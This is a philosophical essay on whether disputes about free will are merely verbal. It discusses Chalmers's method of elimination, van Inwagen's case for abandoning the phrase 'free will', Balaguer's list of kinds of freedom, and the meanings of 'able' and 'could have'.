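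Suppose the parties already agree about what each ability is, who has it and what it is good for. Chalmers argues that if they still ask which of the two is *really* freedom, they can only be asking which one best fits the common use of the word or their ordinary concept. Linguists, psychologists and experimental philosophers can investigate this. The answer may give us some evidence about what we value, since people presumably have some reason for caring about what they call freedom, but it cannot settle whether freedom₁ is enough for desert.

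People outside academic philosophy use a similar technique. *Rationalist Taboo*, a page on LessWrong, an online forum about clear thinking, describes it as banning a word and all its synonyms from a discussion, so that people have to explain what they mean in context. Suppose two people disagree about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. If one means that it makes the air vibrate, and the other that nobody hears anything, they have nothing to argue about once they stop saying "sound". If one of them thinks that the air does not vibrate when nobody is there, the ban will reveal that disagreement too.

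Both techniques rule out replacing a word with a synonym. A sceptic who says that the clerk had no real choice, instead of saying that he was not free, has made no progress. In free will disputes, a strict ban would probably have to cover "choose" and "decide" too, because people disagree about whether someone with only one possible future chooses or decides anything. The main difference is that Chalmers also draws a conclusion from what the parties can or cannot say after the ban, and he thinks it is a mistake to keep banning words in a few cases.

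### Testing pairs of philosophers

Chalmers thinks the dispute between P. F. Strawson and his son Galen may be a real one about moral responsibility. P. F. Strawson thought that resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes belong to ordinary human relationships, and that determinism would give us no reason to abandon them. In a passage that Stephen G. Morris quotes, he added that our readiness to accept the suffering of offenders is "all of a piece" with these attitudes. Galen Strawson holds that nobody is truly responsible for anything. They can state this disagreement without the word "free" by asking whether someone who did not make himself what he is can deserve blame.

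Chalmers gives the dispute between J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom as an example of one that may be merely verbal. Smart thought that threats, punishments and ascriptions of responsibility make sense in a deterministic world because they affect what people do. Pereboom, though a sceptic about free will, also justifies punishment by its future effects. He rejects basic desert, the idea that people deserve blame simply for what they did, but Smart's justification doesn't rely on that idea. They seem to agree that determined people can have a modest degree of responsibility but not a stronger one. If so, they differ only over which degree "free will" requires.

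Each of these pairs includes someone philosophers usually count as a compatibilist and someone who denies that we have free will, so we cannot tell from the labels which dispute is verbal. Morris reports that Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, says in *Freedom Evolves* that a sceptic who accepted Dennett's moral outlook would hold a view "only terminologically different from compatibilism".

Galen Strawson's definition of true responsibility refers to eternal torment, which makes his view harder to compare with his father's. If the father defended only the claim that thieves deserve resentment, and the son attacked only the claim that some people could deserve hell, they could both be right. To find out whether they disagree, we have to compare their views on the same penalty.

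To test this, Morris imagines two ordinary, rational people whose actions were determined. One intentionally did something good and the other something bad. After their deaths, an all-knowing judge considers whether to treat them differently because of these actions alone. The judge's decision will not affect anyone else's behaviour or welfare, so punishment would serve no useful purpose. Morris thinks that compatibilists and incompatibilists who really disagree will give different answers. The question does not contain the words "free" or "responsible", and it does not require eternal torment.

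However, Morris assumes that only incompatibilists would object to treating the two people differently, which is doubtful. Schlick, a compatibilist, would presumably tell the judge to treat them alike because he rejected retribution altogether, not because their actions were determined. We can repair the test by asking the same question about two people whose actions were not determined. A person's objection to retribution is about determinism if it applies only to the deterministic case, but not if it applies to both.

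Morris recommends that everyone in the debate use "moral responsibility" for the kind that would justify retribution, and he challenges those who think the debate is about something else to say what it is. A possible answer is Chalmers's view that for some philosophers, including van Inwagen and John Fischer, the central question is whether people in a deterministic world could do anything other than what they do. Two people might agree that nobody deserves retribution and still disagree about that. Morris notes that several leading compatibilists, including Harry Frankfurt in his best-known essay on the subject, define freedom without mentioning desert. It would be odd to conclude that they have no view about free will. But it is fair to ask whether they think the freedom they describe is enough for desert, because an incompatibilist worried about desert may agree with everything else they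 say.

### Sapolsky and his critics

The 2025 exchange in the journal *Teorema* is a good test case because the parties say openly that they use "free will" differently. Vonasch and colleagues say this is why the facts in Sapolsky's book do not persuade them that free will is an illusion. Sapolsky opens his reply with a joke about a philosopher and a biologist who walk into a bar and find that they define "bar", "into" and "walk" differently. He later says that he and several of his critics are discussing "different free wills".

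Balaguer recommends a procedure much like Chalmers's numbering, but with names instead of numbers. He says we should first name the kinds of freedom that interest us, such as "Hume-freedom" and "Sapolsky-freedom", and then try to find out which of them we have. He thinks Sapolsky was right to define a kind of freedom and argue that we lack it, but should not have called it free will.

Once we do this, much of the dispute disappears. Everybody agrees that nobody is Sapolsky-free, and Vonasch and colleagues say they thought this was obvious before reading the book. Sapolsky grants that people are often Hume-free, and even says this fits the layperson's conventional idea of a free will worth wanting. So when he says there is no free will and Vonasch and colleagues say he has not shown this, they are largely disagreeing about a phrase.

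Some of the disagreement remains when the writers state it without the word "free". Balaguer and Sapolsky still disagree about whether the evidence rules out undetermined torn decisions, and about whether such decisions would be random. Sapolsky says they would be, and Balaguer complains that he gives no argument for this. Mitchell and Sapolsky still disagree about whether biology and environment together determine what a person does.

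Sapolsky and Balaguer also seem to disagree about what matters, but they are addressing different questions. Sapolsky, discussing what explains injustice and misery, says that the freedom to act on our intentions "pales in comparison" to the question of how we came to have them. Balaguer, discussing what makes a life worth living, says that life without the ability to do what we want would be hell. A prisoner could agree with both. He could very much want to be let out and also think it unjust that he was born into circumstances that led him to prison.

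Blame is harder to assess because only one side discusses it. Sapolsky cares about the kind of free will by which people are judged, and in *Determined* he compares hating a person for what they did to hating the earth for quaking. He evidently thinks the willing clerk does not deserve to suffer. Vonasch and colleagues do not mention blame and asked participants only whether people had free will. None of the theses Balaguer sets out to defend in his paper is about blame.

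In Balaguer's procedure, we ask which kinds of freedom we have. Chalmers's version adds the question of what each kind is good for, which is easy to overlook when following Balaguer's. Two people could agree about every kind of freedom on Balaguer's list without ever discovering that they disagree about whether Hume-freedom is enough to make a thief deserve punishment.

The argument about how high to set "the bar" for free will leaves out what a person qualifies for by clearing it. Mele complained that some scientists set the bar absurdly high, and Sapolsky replied in his book that his own bar was neither absurd nor too high. If they could not use the term "free will", they would have to say what the bar is for. If a person must clear it before we can say that she chose her holiday herself, Sapolsky's bar is absurdly high. If she must clear it to deserve suffering, his bar is less obviously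 absurd, although one could still argue that it is too high.

So the exchange does not establish whether Mele and Sapolsky disagree about blame, and somebody would have to ask them to find out. If Mele thinks that people who act on their own preferences can deserve to suffer for it, he and Sapolsky disagree roughly as the two Strawsons do. If he thinks only that blaming people is often useful, and Sapolsky accepts this, then on this point they are more like Smart and Pereboom.

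### Declaring a definition

A more modest proposal is to keep the phrase but state openly what one means by it. *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, opens with a proposed pledge for everyone in the debate. People who take it promise not to change the definition of "free will" implicitly, and to say "I hereby dispute the definition" when they are disputing it. The post defends a compatibilist account, on which having free will means making decisions by weighing options, against the author and podcaster Sam Harris, who thinks free will is an illusion.

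The pledge did not prevent an argument about whether the disagreement was verbal. Several readers who commented on *Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* thought the writer and Harris agreed about how the brain works and differed only about what to call it. The writer admitted there was "very little empirical difference", but hoped the disagreement was more conceptual than purely semantic, because a good account should distinguish choosing orange juice from having a muscle spasm.

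Harris could distinguish a movement that came from a person's desires from one that didn't without using the phrase "free will". A better candidate for a real disagreement is whether conscious thought affects what we do or merely observes it. One commenter thought the quotations from Harris implied the latter, while another was sure he wouldn't say that.

The writer and Harris seem to agree about blame. The follow-up post *Contra Myself on Free Will* restates the writer's earlier conclusion that retributive punishment and hatred make no sense, because nobody is ultimately the author of what he is. Harris also opposes retribution. So if Harris agrees that conscious thought affects what we do, their dispute looks almost entirely verbal.

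Pledging to keep to one definition of "free will" stops a person from winning an argument by quietly switching between the constraint account and the independence account. But two people could keep the pledge and still argue only about each other's definitions. If they couldn't use the phrase, they would have to look for something else to disagree about.

### When there are no other words

If two people cannot state their disagreement without using a certain word, they may disagree only about the word, or they may have no other words for what they disagree about. Chalmers calls the second case vocabulary exhaustion. He imagines a language whose only moral word is "good". Its speakers could not state a moral disagreement without that word, but it would not follow that their moral disagreements were only about the word.

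Suppose that a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who thinks that the rightness of an action depends on its results, agree about all the circumstances and results of an action but disagree about whether it was right. If we bar the word "right", they can still disagree about whether the person ought to have done it. If we then bar "ought", "wrong", "should" and the rest, they have no words left to state their disagreement. Chalmers still considers it a real disagreement rather than a verbal one. He says that they have reached bedrock, because the concept of "ought" is so basic that no simpler terms would make it clearer. He thinks that the concepts of consciousness and existence may also be bedrock.

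Disputes about free will may end in this way too. Two people might agree about the willing clerk's wishes, their causes and the effects of sending him to prison, but disagree about whether he deserves to go there. They can replace "deserves" with "it would be fair" or "he could not justly complain", but these are hardly more basic. Chalmers thinks the bedrock for the Strawsons is moral responsibility, and for van Inwagen and Fischer it is the concept of what a person could have done. This leaves open whether "responsible" and "could" are clear enough to serve as bedrock.

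He also mentions that some philosophers, perhaps Kantians, might regard "free" itself as a bedrock concept. Two people might then agree about causes, abilities and blame but still have a real disagreement about whether someone was free. Convincing examples are hard to find. Kant explained transcendental freedom in other terms, and people can argue, without using the word "freedom", about whether anyone has the power he described.

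Chalmers thinks we should rarely accept that a concept is bedrock, because the claim is an easy way to avoid explaining oneself. For example, if two people agree about an object's engine, wheels, history and use but disagree about whether it is a car, nobody would think their disagreement revealed anything deep about cars. He has no foolproof way to tell whether a concept is bedrock. It is more likely to be if it keeps appearing in definitions of other concepts but resists definition itself, or if nobody can find a more basic disagreement beneath disputes about it.

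The verdict also depends on one's view of morality. Some moral subjectivists think moral words express the speaker's preferences. On that view, people who agree on all the other facts but disagree about what the clerk deserves are not really contradicting each other, so the dispute between the Strawsons might turn out to be verbal. The method of elimination cannot settle whether these subjectivists are right, but it does move the argument from "free" to "deserves", and most people would find it easier to say why they care about what someone deserves.

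### When the word itself matters

A verbal dispute can also have important consequences. If a law forbids torture, judges have to decide which acts count as torture, and they cannot settle a case just by distinguishing two senses of the word. Contracts and promises raise similar questions. If a contract is valid only when someone has signed it "of her own free will", whether the threatened clerk would meet that condition is partly a question about what the phrase means, but the answer may determine whether someone loses her house.

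Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" also influence how people feel about the things they describe, and the same may be true of "free". A newspaper reader who learns that a thief acted of his own free will may conclude that he deserves whatever punishment he gets, without asking whether the reporter meant only that nobody forced him. Because of such effects, Chalmers thinks we can reasonably argue about what a word *ought* to mean, a subject C. S. Peirce called the ethics of terminology. If "free will" helps us distinguish between actions we should judge differently, that is a reason to use it for the ability to do what one wants, which people often have. If it mainly encourages people to support retribution, that is a reason to reserve it for the ability to ultimately originate one's choices, so that we can say nobody has it.

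## The case for dropping the word "free"

People who stop using the term "free will" don't need to argue about what it should mean. William James proposed giving up the word "freedom" in 1884. Van Inwagen and Balaguer have since argued, for different reasons, that the phrase "free will" gets in the way of the questions worth asking.

### William James on freedom and chance

In *The Dilemma of Determinism* (1884), a lecture to Harvard divinity students, James announced that he would argue for an open future without using the word "freedom". He thought the word's flattering associations had so overshadowed the rest of its meaning that determinists and their opponents both claimed it. Old-fashioned "hard" determinists had been willing to talk about fatality and the bondage of the will. In a passage quoted on the website Stafforini, James complained that their "soft" successors avoided such harsh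 words and said that determinism's real name is freedom. He called this "a quagmire of evasion" and thought it had smothered a question of fact.

The question of fact was whether more than one future is possible. James thought that the parts of the universe have some "loose play", so that some of them do not settle what all the others will be, and he called this looseness "chance". In an excerpt on the website HKU Philosophy, he says that determinism's main support is people's dislike of that idea. When he told friends that any one of several things might happen, it sounded to them like madness. James answered that "chance" is a purely negative word, and that calling an event chance means only that nothing else guaranteed it in advance. He might walk home from the lecture along Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street, and either walk would look sensible afterwards.

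James's word "chance" had one advantage, which was that no determinist was likely to claim it for his own side. But most libertarians want more than chance. Kant wanted a power that was neither determined nor "blind chance", and Balaguer requires that a free person control which option she takes. Their opponents doubt that anyone could control an undetermined choice. We can use James's vocabulary to ask whether the future is open, but we need other words to ask whether an open future would give anyone control over it.

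James was also unfair to the soft determinists. Ayer could have agreed with him that whether loose play exists is a question of fact, and still have asked why we treat a clerk at gunpoint differently from one who steals willingly. That is a separate question, so asking it does not evade James's.

### Van Inwagen's argument against the phrase

Van Inwagen's advice to stop saying "free will" rests on a view about how philosophers' words get their meanings. His argument runs roughly as follows:

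1. Philosophers should use a word either in its ordinary sense or as a well-defined technical term.
2. In ordinary speech, "free will" means either the absence of coercion, which is not what philosophers are arguing about, or almost nothing.
3. Philosophers once had a clear technical definition of the phrase, but they no longer share one.
4. So "free will" is neither an ordinary word nor a well-defined technical term, and philosophers should stop using it.

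To support the second step, van Inwagen imagines an ordinary citizen called Sally. If she signed a contract of her own free will, then nobody threatened her with unpleasant consequences for refusing, and everybody knows that people sometimes sign things without being threatened. In a 2015 lecture, published in Jansen and Näger's *Peter van Inwagen* (2018), he adds that people who wonder how we can have free will if God foresees everything are not wondering how we could be uncoerced, since foreknowledge does not even look like a threat.

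Sally then reads a headline saying that psychologists have shown free will to be an illusion. She thinks she understands it, and she does not take it to mean that everyone acts under threat. Van Inwagen thinks she does not understand it, because the term "free will" lost its meaning as it passed from scholarly writing into everyday speech, as "energy" did when acupuncturists began to talk about correcting its flow.

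Van Inwagen later qualified this, because the headline reminded him of Benjamin Libet's experiments, which on a common interpretation show that our conscious decisions are not among the causes of what we do. He admits that ordinary people would say that someone whose conscious decisions had no effect on her actions lacked free will. But he thinks this tells us little about what "free will" means, just as you wouldn't know what "adversarial quasi-inversion" was if he told you only that this relation never holds between an object and its perfect duplicate.

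The third step concerns the 1960s definition, on which a person did something freely if she did it and could have done otherwise. Van Inwagen says that this was only an abbreviation. An abbreviation cannot be mistaken, whereas a definition of knowledge as justified true belief can be, because it is meant to describe something people already talk about.

Other philosophers mistook the abbreviation for a theory and corrected it. Galen Strawson wrote that a free agent is one who can be truly responsible for her actions. Robert Kane argued that the debate about the ability to do otherwise will never end, but that fortunately the concept of free will also includes being ultimately responsible for what one does. Van Inwagen replies that there is no such concept, and that the definition was "improved into uselessness".

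He compares arguments about what free will really is to an imaginary quarrel about "realism". One philosopher insists that realism is the belief that there are universals, things like redness that many objects share. Another says it is the belief that propositions are objectively true or false. A third says they are both confused, because realism is the belief that there is a material world outside our minds. The quarrel is silly because "realism" is a technical term that means whatever a given author says it means.

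Van Inwagen says that from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s nearly all analytic philosophers writing in English meant the same thing by "free will", whichever side they were on. Part of his evidence is that the translators of a 1978 German anthology did not hesitate to write "freier Wille". This is weak evidence, since they would probably have translated the phrase literally whatever it meant. Frankfurt's 1971 paper is also a well-known exception. It explains free will as being free to have the will one wants, not as being able to act differently, and one of its examples is an addict who wishes that his craving did not move him. Still, the agreement was wide enough that compatibilists and incompatibilists were answering the same question, unlike Hobbes and Bramhall.

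Van Inwagen did not always want to drop the phrase "free will". In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), as quoted in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), he used it "out of respect for tradition". He kept it in *How to Think about the Problem of Free Will* (2008), where the "free-will thesis" implies that we were sometimes "able to refrain" from something we did (quoted in Piippo 2011). Compatibilism is then the view that this thesis and determinism could both be true. He also thought the phrase had entered everyday speech with its philosophical meaning almost undamaged, citing a film in which the Devil complains about free will.

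In 2008 his main target was the pair of phrases "libertarian free will" and "compatibilist free will", which suggest that the two sides believe in different things. On his definition, they disagree about whether the same thing could exist in a deterministic world. Similarly, two doctors who disagree about whether a patient can recover without surgery don't believe in two different kinds of recovery, surgical and non-surgical.

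In 2017 van Inwagen published an essay whose title replaced some of the letters of "free will" with asterisks, the way swear words are censored. As of 2025 he still objects to the term "libertarian free will", but he now thinks "free will" can't be salvaged either.

### The problem without the word

Van Inwagen challenges anyone who wants to keep the term "free will" to ask whether she could say everything she wants to say with it in other words. If she could not, he thinks she should be suspicious. He says he could rewrite *An Essay on Free Will* without the word "free" and keep the same arguments and conclusions. In the lecture, he says a piece of philosophy suffers from "verbal essentialism" if nobody could state its thesis without one particular technical term.

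The challenge resembles Chalmers's method of elimination, but Chalmers allows that a few basic concepts may have no substitutes. Van Inwagen's version is very easy to meet if taken literally, because one can always use a synonym. He evidently wants something stricter, since his own restatement also avoids "freedom", "freely" and "could have done otherwise".

The restatement in his 2025 paper consists of two problems:

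- **Problem 1.** Someone is trying to decide between two courses of action and cannot take both. If determinism is true, is it possible that she is able to take the one and also able to take the other?
- **Problem 2.** Suppose that everyone in her position is unable to take at least one of the two courses. Has anything ever been anyone's fault?

We can put both problems to the case of the willing clerk. Was he able to leave the money in the drawer, given that his world had only one possible future? If not, is it his fault that the money is gone? One compatibilist may say that he was able to leave it. Another may say that he was not, but that the loss is his fault anyway, because (as Frankfurt argued in 1969) a person can be responsible for what he did even if he could not have done otherwise. Both of them might sum up their view by saying that the clerk was free. Van Inwagen's wording makes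 it obvious that they disagree about what the clerk could do, and this is a real advantage of dropping the word. (His own answer to Problem 2 is that nothing would be anyone's fault, for reasons that have to do with what we can sensibly advise people to do.)

His lecture combines the two problems into one puzzle, which he calls the Culpability Problem. He uses the example of a woman who spends January choosing between studying piano at Juilliard and law at Harvard. We would normally say that during that month she was able to accept either offer. Van Inwagen thinks that there are seemingly unanswerable arguments for each of the following claims:

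- If determinism is true, nobody is ever able to take either of two courses in this way.
- If determinism is false, nobody is able to do so either. (This is a version of the worry that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck.)
- If nobody is ever able to do so, nothing is anyone's fault.

Yet it seems obvious that some things are someone's fault. Van Inwagen's example is a professor who accepts a student's offer of sex in return for top marks, and so loses his job and ruins his family. Either at least one of the arguments contains a mistake, or it is an illusion that anybody is ever to blame. Van Inwagen wants to know which is true and, if there is a mistake, where it is. He says he has given up on the problem because it is too hard for him. He doesn't mind what anyone calls the problem, and suggests "Arthur" as an alternative name.

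This supports his advice better than anything he says about the history of the phrase. The difficulty has remained since he stopped using the word "free", so it was not only about the word.

But the restated problem leaves out some of what philosophers have discussed under the old name. Galen Strawson thinks that nobody is truly responsible for a choice, even if she was able to choose differently, because she did not make herself the sort of person who would choose as she did. Problem 2 leaves out this worry because it asks about fault only on the supposition that people lack that ability. Van Inwagen allows that philosophers may do valuable work on other problems, just as social psychologists may do valuable work that is irrelevant to astrophysics. But Strawson's worry is more closely related to van Inwagen's problem than that, since it is about whether anyone is ever to blame. Strawson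 can also state it without "free", so at least three questions remain after the word is dropped, and van Inwagen chose the two that he finds most troubling.

### How "compatibilism" changed its meaning

Van Inwagen also complains that "rot" has set in among the labels for positions on free will. Campbell, Mickelson and White (2023), in *A Companion to Free Will*, trace how this happened. (This is Joseph Campbell, not the C. A. Campbell who criticised Schlick.) Philosophers used to classify one another by asking whether determinism is true and whether we have free will. Hard determinists accepted determinism and denied free will, soft determinists accepted both, and libertarians denied determinism and accepted free will. People who denied both had no label.

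Keith Lehrer seems to have coined "compatibilism" and "incompatibilism" in the 1960s, and van Inwagen's 1983 book popularized them. With these labels, philosophers could ask whether determinism would rule out free will without settling whether determinism is true. The labels were clear as long as everyone who used them took "free will" to mean the ability to do otherwise and assumed that it was possible for humans to have it.

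Frankfurt's argument that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise led many philosophers to define free will more loosely. Some began to use "compatibilism" for the view that *moral responsibility* can exist in a deterministic world. Van Inwagen objects to this use. The distinction matters because a person can believe that determinism allows moral responsibility without believing that it allows the ability to do otherwise. John Fischer's "semi-compatibilism", for example, is the view that people in a deterministic world could be responsible even if none of them could do otherwise.

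Kristin Mickelson, who wrote the *Companion*'s chapter on the two labels, points out a further ambiguity. "Free will is incompatible with determinism" may mean that the two cannot exist together, or that determinism is what takes free will away. These come apart in the case of Galen Strawson, who thinks that nobody could have free will in any world. It follows that nobody could have it in a deterministic world, but determinism is not to blame, any more than Paris is to blame for the fact that nobody can draw a square circle there. Whether Strawson is an incompatibilist therefore depends on the definition:

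| What "incompatibilism" means | Does Galen Strawson accept it? |
|---|---|
| Determinism would rule out the ability to do otherwise, which human beings could have in a world without determinism | No |
| Determinism would prevent people from having free will, however one defines it | No |
| Free will cannot exist in a deterministic world, for whatever reason | Yes |

Some philosophers who adopt the middle definition call everyone who rejects it a compatibilist. On their usage, Strawson is a compatibilist who thinks free will is impossible.

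Mickelson recommends giving up the old labels. She uses "incompossibilism" for the view that free will and determinism cannot exist together, and treats explaining why they cannot as a separate problem. But she keeps the term "free will" in her own statement of the question.

Dropping the word "free" would not remove the ambiguity she describes, because the word is not its source. The ambiguity also affects van Inwagen's Problem 1, which asks what is possible if determinism is true. Someone who thinks that nobody in any world is ever able to take either of two courses must answer that this ability is impossible in a deterministic world, and so will sound as if they think determinism is the obstacle. According to the Culpability Problem, there are seemingly unanswerable arguments that nobody ever has this ability.

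### Balaguer on planets and kinds of freedom

Balaguer would also like to move the discussion away from "free will", but he does not think that the phrase is meaningless or that arguments about it are silly. His claim, in *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*, is that these arguments tell us nothing worth knowing about how human beings make decisions. He distinguishes four questions:

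- Is free will compatible with determinism?
- Do human beings have free will?
- What is free will?
- Which kinds of freedom do human beings have?

He thinks that whether free will is compatible with determinism depends on what free will is. We can list all the kinds of freedom that philosophers have defined and ask whether each could exist in a deterministic world. The answers are nearly always obvious. Hume-freedom could, since our desires might have causes and still lead us to act. So could Frankfurt's kind, which is control over which of one's desires one acts on. Libertarian freedom could not, because its definition requires indeterminism. The remaining question is which item on the list is free will. If we knew that, and also which items human beings have, we would know whether human beings have free will.

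Balaguer argues that, of the two remaining questions, only the one about kinds is about us. He imagines two linguists, Carstairs and Caruthers, who disagree about the meaning of "planet". Astronomers have found an object beyond Pluto, named Wilma, that is a planet only if Carstairs is right about the word. The truth of "there is a tenth planet" therefore depends on which linguist is right (Balaguer is counting Pluto as the ninth). But neither linguist is doing astronomy, because if the astronomers know how big Wilma is, what it is made of and how it moves, they have nothing left to find out about it.

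Balaguer then supposes that nobody has seen Wilma, and that astronomers suspect it exists only because something is disturbing Pluto's orbit. Caruthers announces that he has settled whether there is a tenth planet. He says there is not, because Wilma would not count as a planet even if it exists. He may be right about the word "planet", but he has told us nothing about the solar system. Balaguer thinks definitions of free will work in the same way. If Hume's definition is correct, we have free will because people obviously do what they want some of the time, but we knew that about people before we accepted the definition.

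Someone might object that studying ordinary usage is not enough to find out what free will is. Perhaps a good definition must also pick out a kind of freedom that is coherent, or that people actually have. Balaguer replies that we would then have to learn the facts about people first and use them to choose the definition, so we would learn nothing more about people from the definition itself.

Balaguer responds in the same way to the suggestion that free will is whatever kind of freedom moral responsibility requires. We can define one kind of responsibility that requires only Hume-freedom, another that requires libertarian freedom, and so on. Suppose we know that human beings have the first kind but not the second. If we still wonder which of them is *really* moral responsibility, he thinks our question is about the phrase "moral responsibility" and not about human beings.

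He thinks the philosophers who invent definitions are useful, because each new definition describes another kind of freedom that people might or might not have. But he considers the argument about which definition is correct irrelevant to understanding human decisions. Since we plainly have most of the kinds that compatibilists describe, the main open question on his list is whether we have the libertarian kind. On this view, compatibilism and libertarianism about the facts could both be correct, because human beings might have libertarian freedom while the ordinary phrase "free will" refers only to something like Hume-freedom.

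In an interview, *A dialogue on Free Will*, Balaguer imagines that we have precisely defined ten kinds of freedom and know which of them we possess. He says we might still not know whether we have free will, "but so what?" He also says the ordinary concept is probably too imprecise for there to be a correct answer about whether free will is compatible with determinism.

Balaguer and van Inwagen disagree about what is wrong with the phrase "free will". Balaguer thinks there is a messy ordinary concept of free will that linguists or experimental philosophers could study. Van Inwagen thinks there is nothing to study beyond the narrow sense in which someone signs a contract of her own free will. Balaguer replaces the phrase with a list of labelled freedoms, and van Inwagen replaces it with "able" and "fault".

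They also disagree about the ability to do otherwise. Balaguer admits that this is an exception to his rule, because it is not obvious whether someone in a deterministic world could have it. He says this is because the definition is unfinished, and that once we say what "able" means, the answer will be as obvious as it is for the rest of the list. Van Inwagen thinks every English speaker understands "able", and that Problem 1 is a hard question about the world. If Balaguer is right, van Inwagen has replaced an argument about the word "free" with one about "able".

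### Whether people can share a subject without a definition

Van Inwagen's first step, that a philosophical term should be either an ordinary word or a well-defined technical one, may be too strict. Biologists have several competing definitions of "species" but can still disagree about the same animals. People can use a term to discuss the same subject before anyone has defined it well, and the debate about free will may be at that stage.

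There is some evidence that ordinary speakers have something in mind when they talk about free will. In a survey by Vonasch and colleagues, most participants attributed free will to people choosing films but not to a man under a compliance drug. Asking about a term they didn't understand, such as "adversarial quasi-inversion", would not produce results like these. Balaguer similarly argues that if we discovered that Martians had been controlling all our choices by remote control, we would conclude that we lacked free will, not that free will was control by Martians. Van Inwagen could say that these cases are close enough to coercion for the narrow sense to cover them, but neither case involves a threat.

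Ordinary usage helps much less, however, on the point that philosophers dispute. In the survey by Wisniewski and colleagues, most people who accepted a compatibilist definition also accepted an incompatibilist one. Sally probably means more by "free will" than van Inwagen allows, but not enough to determine whether the willing clerk has it.

Daniel Dennett argues that we should correct the popular idea of free will but keep the phrase, much as we still talk about colour after learning from physicists that atoms have none. Van Inwagen replies in the lecture that people make true statements about colours all the time, such as that a dark green car left the scene of the accident. He thinks that the popular idea of free will either does not exist or is nothing like Dennett's replacement. He compares Dennett to someone who announces that the fountain of youth is real but is actually a regimen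 of diet and exercise.

The comparison is funny but not quite fair. The regimen gives us very little of what people wanted from the fountain, while Dennett's free will includes freedom from coercion and delusion. These freedoms matter when we decide whom to blame, which is one of the main things people have wanted free will for.

Philosophers may have a shared subject too. Mickelson says that if a definition of free will is precise, one side will complain that it assumes the other side's view, and if it is loose, the two sides may be talking about different things. But she says most philosophers who gave up the 1960s definition now agree that "free will" refers to a kind of control a person needs to be morally responsible.

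If philosophers use "free will" for the control a person needs to deserve blame, they may be giving rival answers to the same question, such as what control a thief must have had to be blameworthy, and one of them could be wrong. This makes them unlike van Inwagen's three philosophers quarrelling about realism, whose doctrines have little to do with one another. Van Inwagen's claim that nobody can get free will wrong is therefore false of philosophers who use the phrase this way.

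In 2008 van Inwagen told his readers, with good reason, never to define free will as whatever freedom moral responsibility requires. On that definition, responsibility automatically requires free will, so we can no longer use these words to ask whether a person has to be able to do otherwise for anything to be her fault. It is better to ask that question directly.

Having a shared subject is a weak reason to keep the phrase "free will." Philosophers who mean "the control a person needs to deserve blame" can say so, and they will lose nothing and be misunderstood less often. Van Inwagen was wrong to say that they have no subject, but they can still follow his advice.

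### Choosing what goes on Balaguer's list

Another doubt concerns Balaguer's claim that whenever somebody thinks of a new kind of freedom, we can define it and add it to the list. We could define "ear-freedom" as the ability to wiggle one's ears, which some people certainly have and others lack. But it would be absurd to list it next to Hume-freedom, presumably because nobody thinks ear-freedom has anything to do with control, blame or a life worth living. So anyone who draws up the list already has a rough idea of what the kinds of freedom are supposed to be good for.

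Balaguer can accept this. Astronomers measure Wilma's size and orbit, and not its resemblance to a potato, because size and orbit interest them, but their interests do not change the facts about Wilma. Similarly, our interests may determine which facts about human decisions we look for without determining what we find. Balaguer claims only that arguing over the correct definition of free will adds nothing to those facts, and the doubt about the list does not undermine that claim.

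There is a limit to what we gain by asking which kinds of freedom we have instead of whether we have free will. Suppose a judge knows everything on Balaguer's list about the willing clerk, namely that he is Hume-free but not libertarian-free, and that he is responsible in the sense that requires only Hume-freedom. The judge still has to decide whether it would be fair to send him to prison.

Balaguer considers the suggestion that we should prefer the kind of responsibility that is fair, and answers that each kind has its own kind of fairness. He thinks that if we ask which is really fair, we can only be asking about the ordinary notion of fairness. This seems doubtful, because the judge must either imprison the clerk or release him, even if each is fair in some sense. If a linguist told her exactly how people use the word "fair", she could still wonder whether they were right to treat thieves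 as they do. Chalmers would say that she may have reached a bedrock concept. A philosopher who thinks that moral words express our preferences would say that she only has to make up her mind. On either view, she could not settle the matter by consulting the list of freedoms or by learning which of them is free will.

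## Whether "able" and "responsible" are clearer than "free"

People who stop saying "free" mostly say "able" and "responsible" instead. Van Inwagen, for example, asks what people are able to do and whether anything is ever their fault. Switching words doesn't help if philosophers disagree about the new words as much as they did about "free", and Balaguer suspects that they do disagree that much about "able". The other familiar pair, "caused" and "compelled", gives less trouble because people can keep the two apart once someone explains the difference.

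### Two meanings of "could have"

The sentence "he could have done otherwise" has two relevant meanings, which J. L. Austin seems to have been the first to point out. Van Inwagen illustrates them with someone who says "you could have ended my career" to a colleague who has just given a press conference. In one version, the colleague spoke carelessly, and the career survived only because the journalists were too dim to make the connection. Here "you could have" means that the career nearly ended. In the other, she knew about a bank account in the Cayman Islands and had a motive for revenge, but kept quiet. Here "you could have" means that she had the power to end it.

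The difference matters for the willing clerk. If determinism is true, then by definition there was no chance, given the past and the laws of nature, that he would leave the money in the drawer. The definition alone does not imply that he was unable to leave it, so anyone who thinks he was needs an argument. Van Inwagen complains that compatibilists such as Dennett miss this. They take their opponents' premise to be that a responsible person might have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. Incompatibilists did generally believe this, he says, but as a conclusion. Their premise was that a responsible person was *able* to act differently.

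He therefore recommends "was able to", while admitting that it is not perfect. One problem is that "the firefighters were able to save the house" normally implies that they saved it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), some sentences about ability in many languages entail that the person actually performed the action. So "the clerk was able to leave the money" has to mean that he had the power to leave it, whether or not he did. It is easy to stipulate this meaning but much harder to explain what having such a power amounts to.

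### "He would have, if he had tried"

Compatibilists have traditionally relied on the conditional analysis, which says that a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried (or, in some versions, if she chose or wanted to). *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* (Sekatskaya and Schurz 2021) traces this analysis from Hume through G. E. Moore to Ayer. Many analytic philosophers accepted it until Austin and Keith Lehrer criticised it in the 1950s and 1960s.

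If the analysis is correct, people in a deterministic world have many abilities that they never use. The willing clerk would have left the money if he had decided to, whatever made him decide to take it, so he was able to leave it. The compulsive clerk decided to leave it but took it anyway, so he was not able to leave it. Both verdicts are plausible, and the analysis yields them without using "able" or a synonym.

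Austin's first worry was about the word "if". "He will pant if he runs" does not imply that he will pant, but "I can if I choose" does imply that I can, whether I choose to or not. Analyzing "he could have" as "he could have if he had chosen" therefore explains nothing, because the longer sentence already implies that he had the ability, so the analysis has to use "would" instead of "could".

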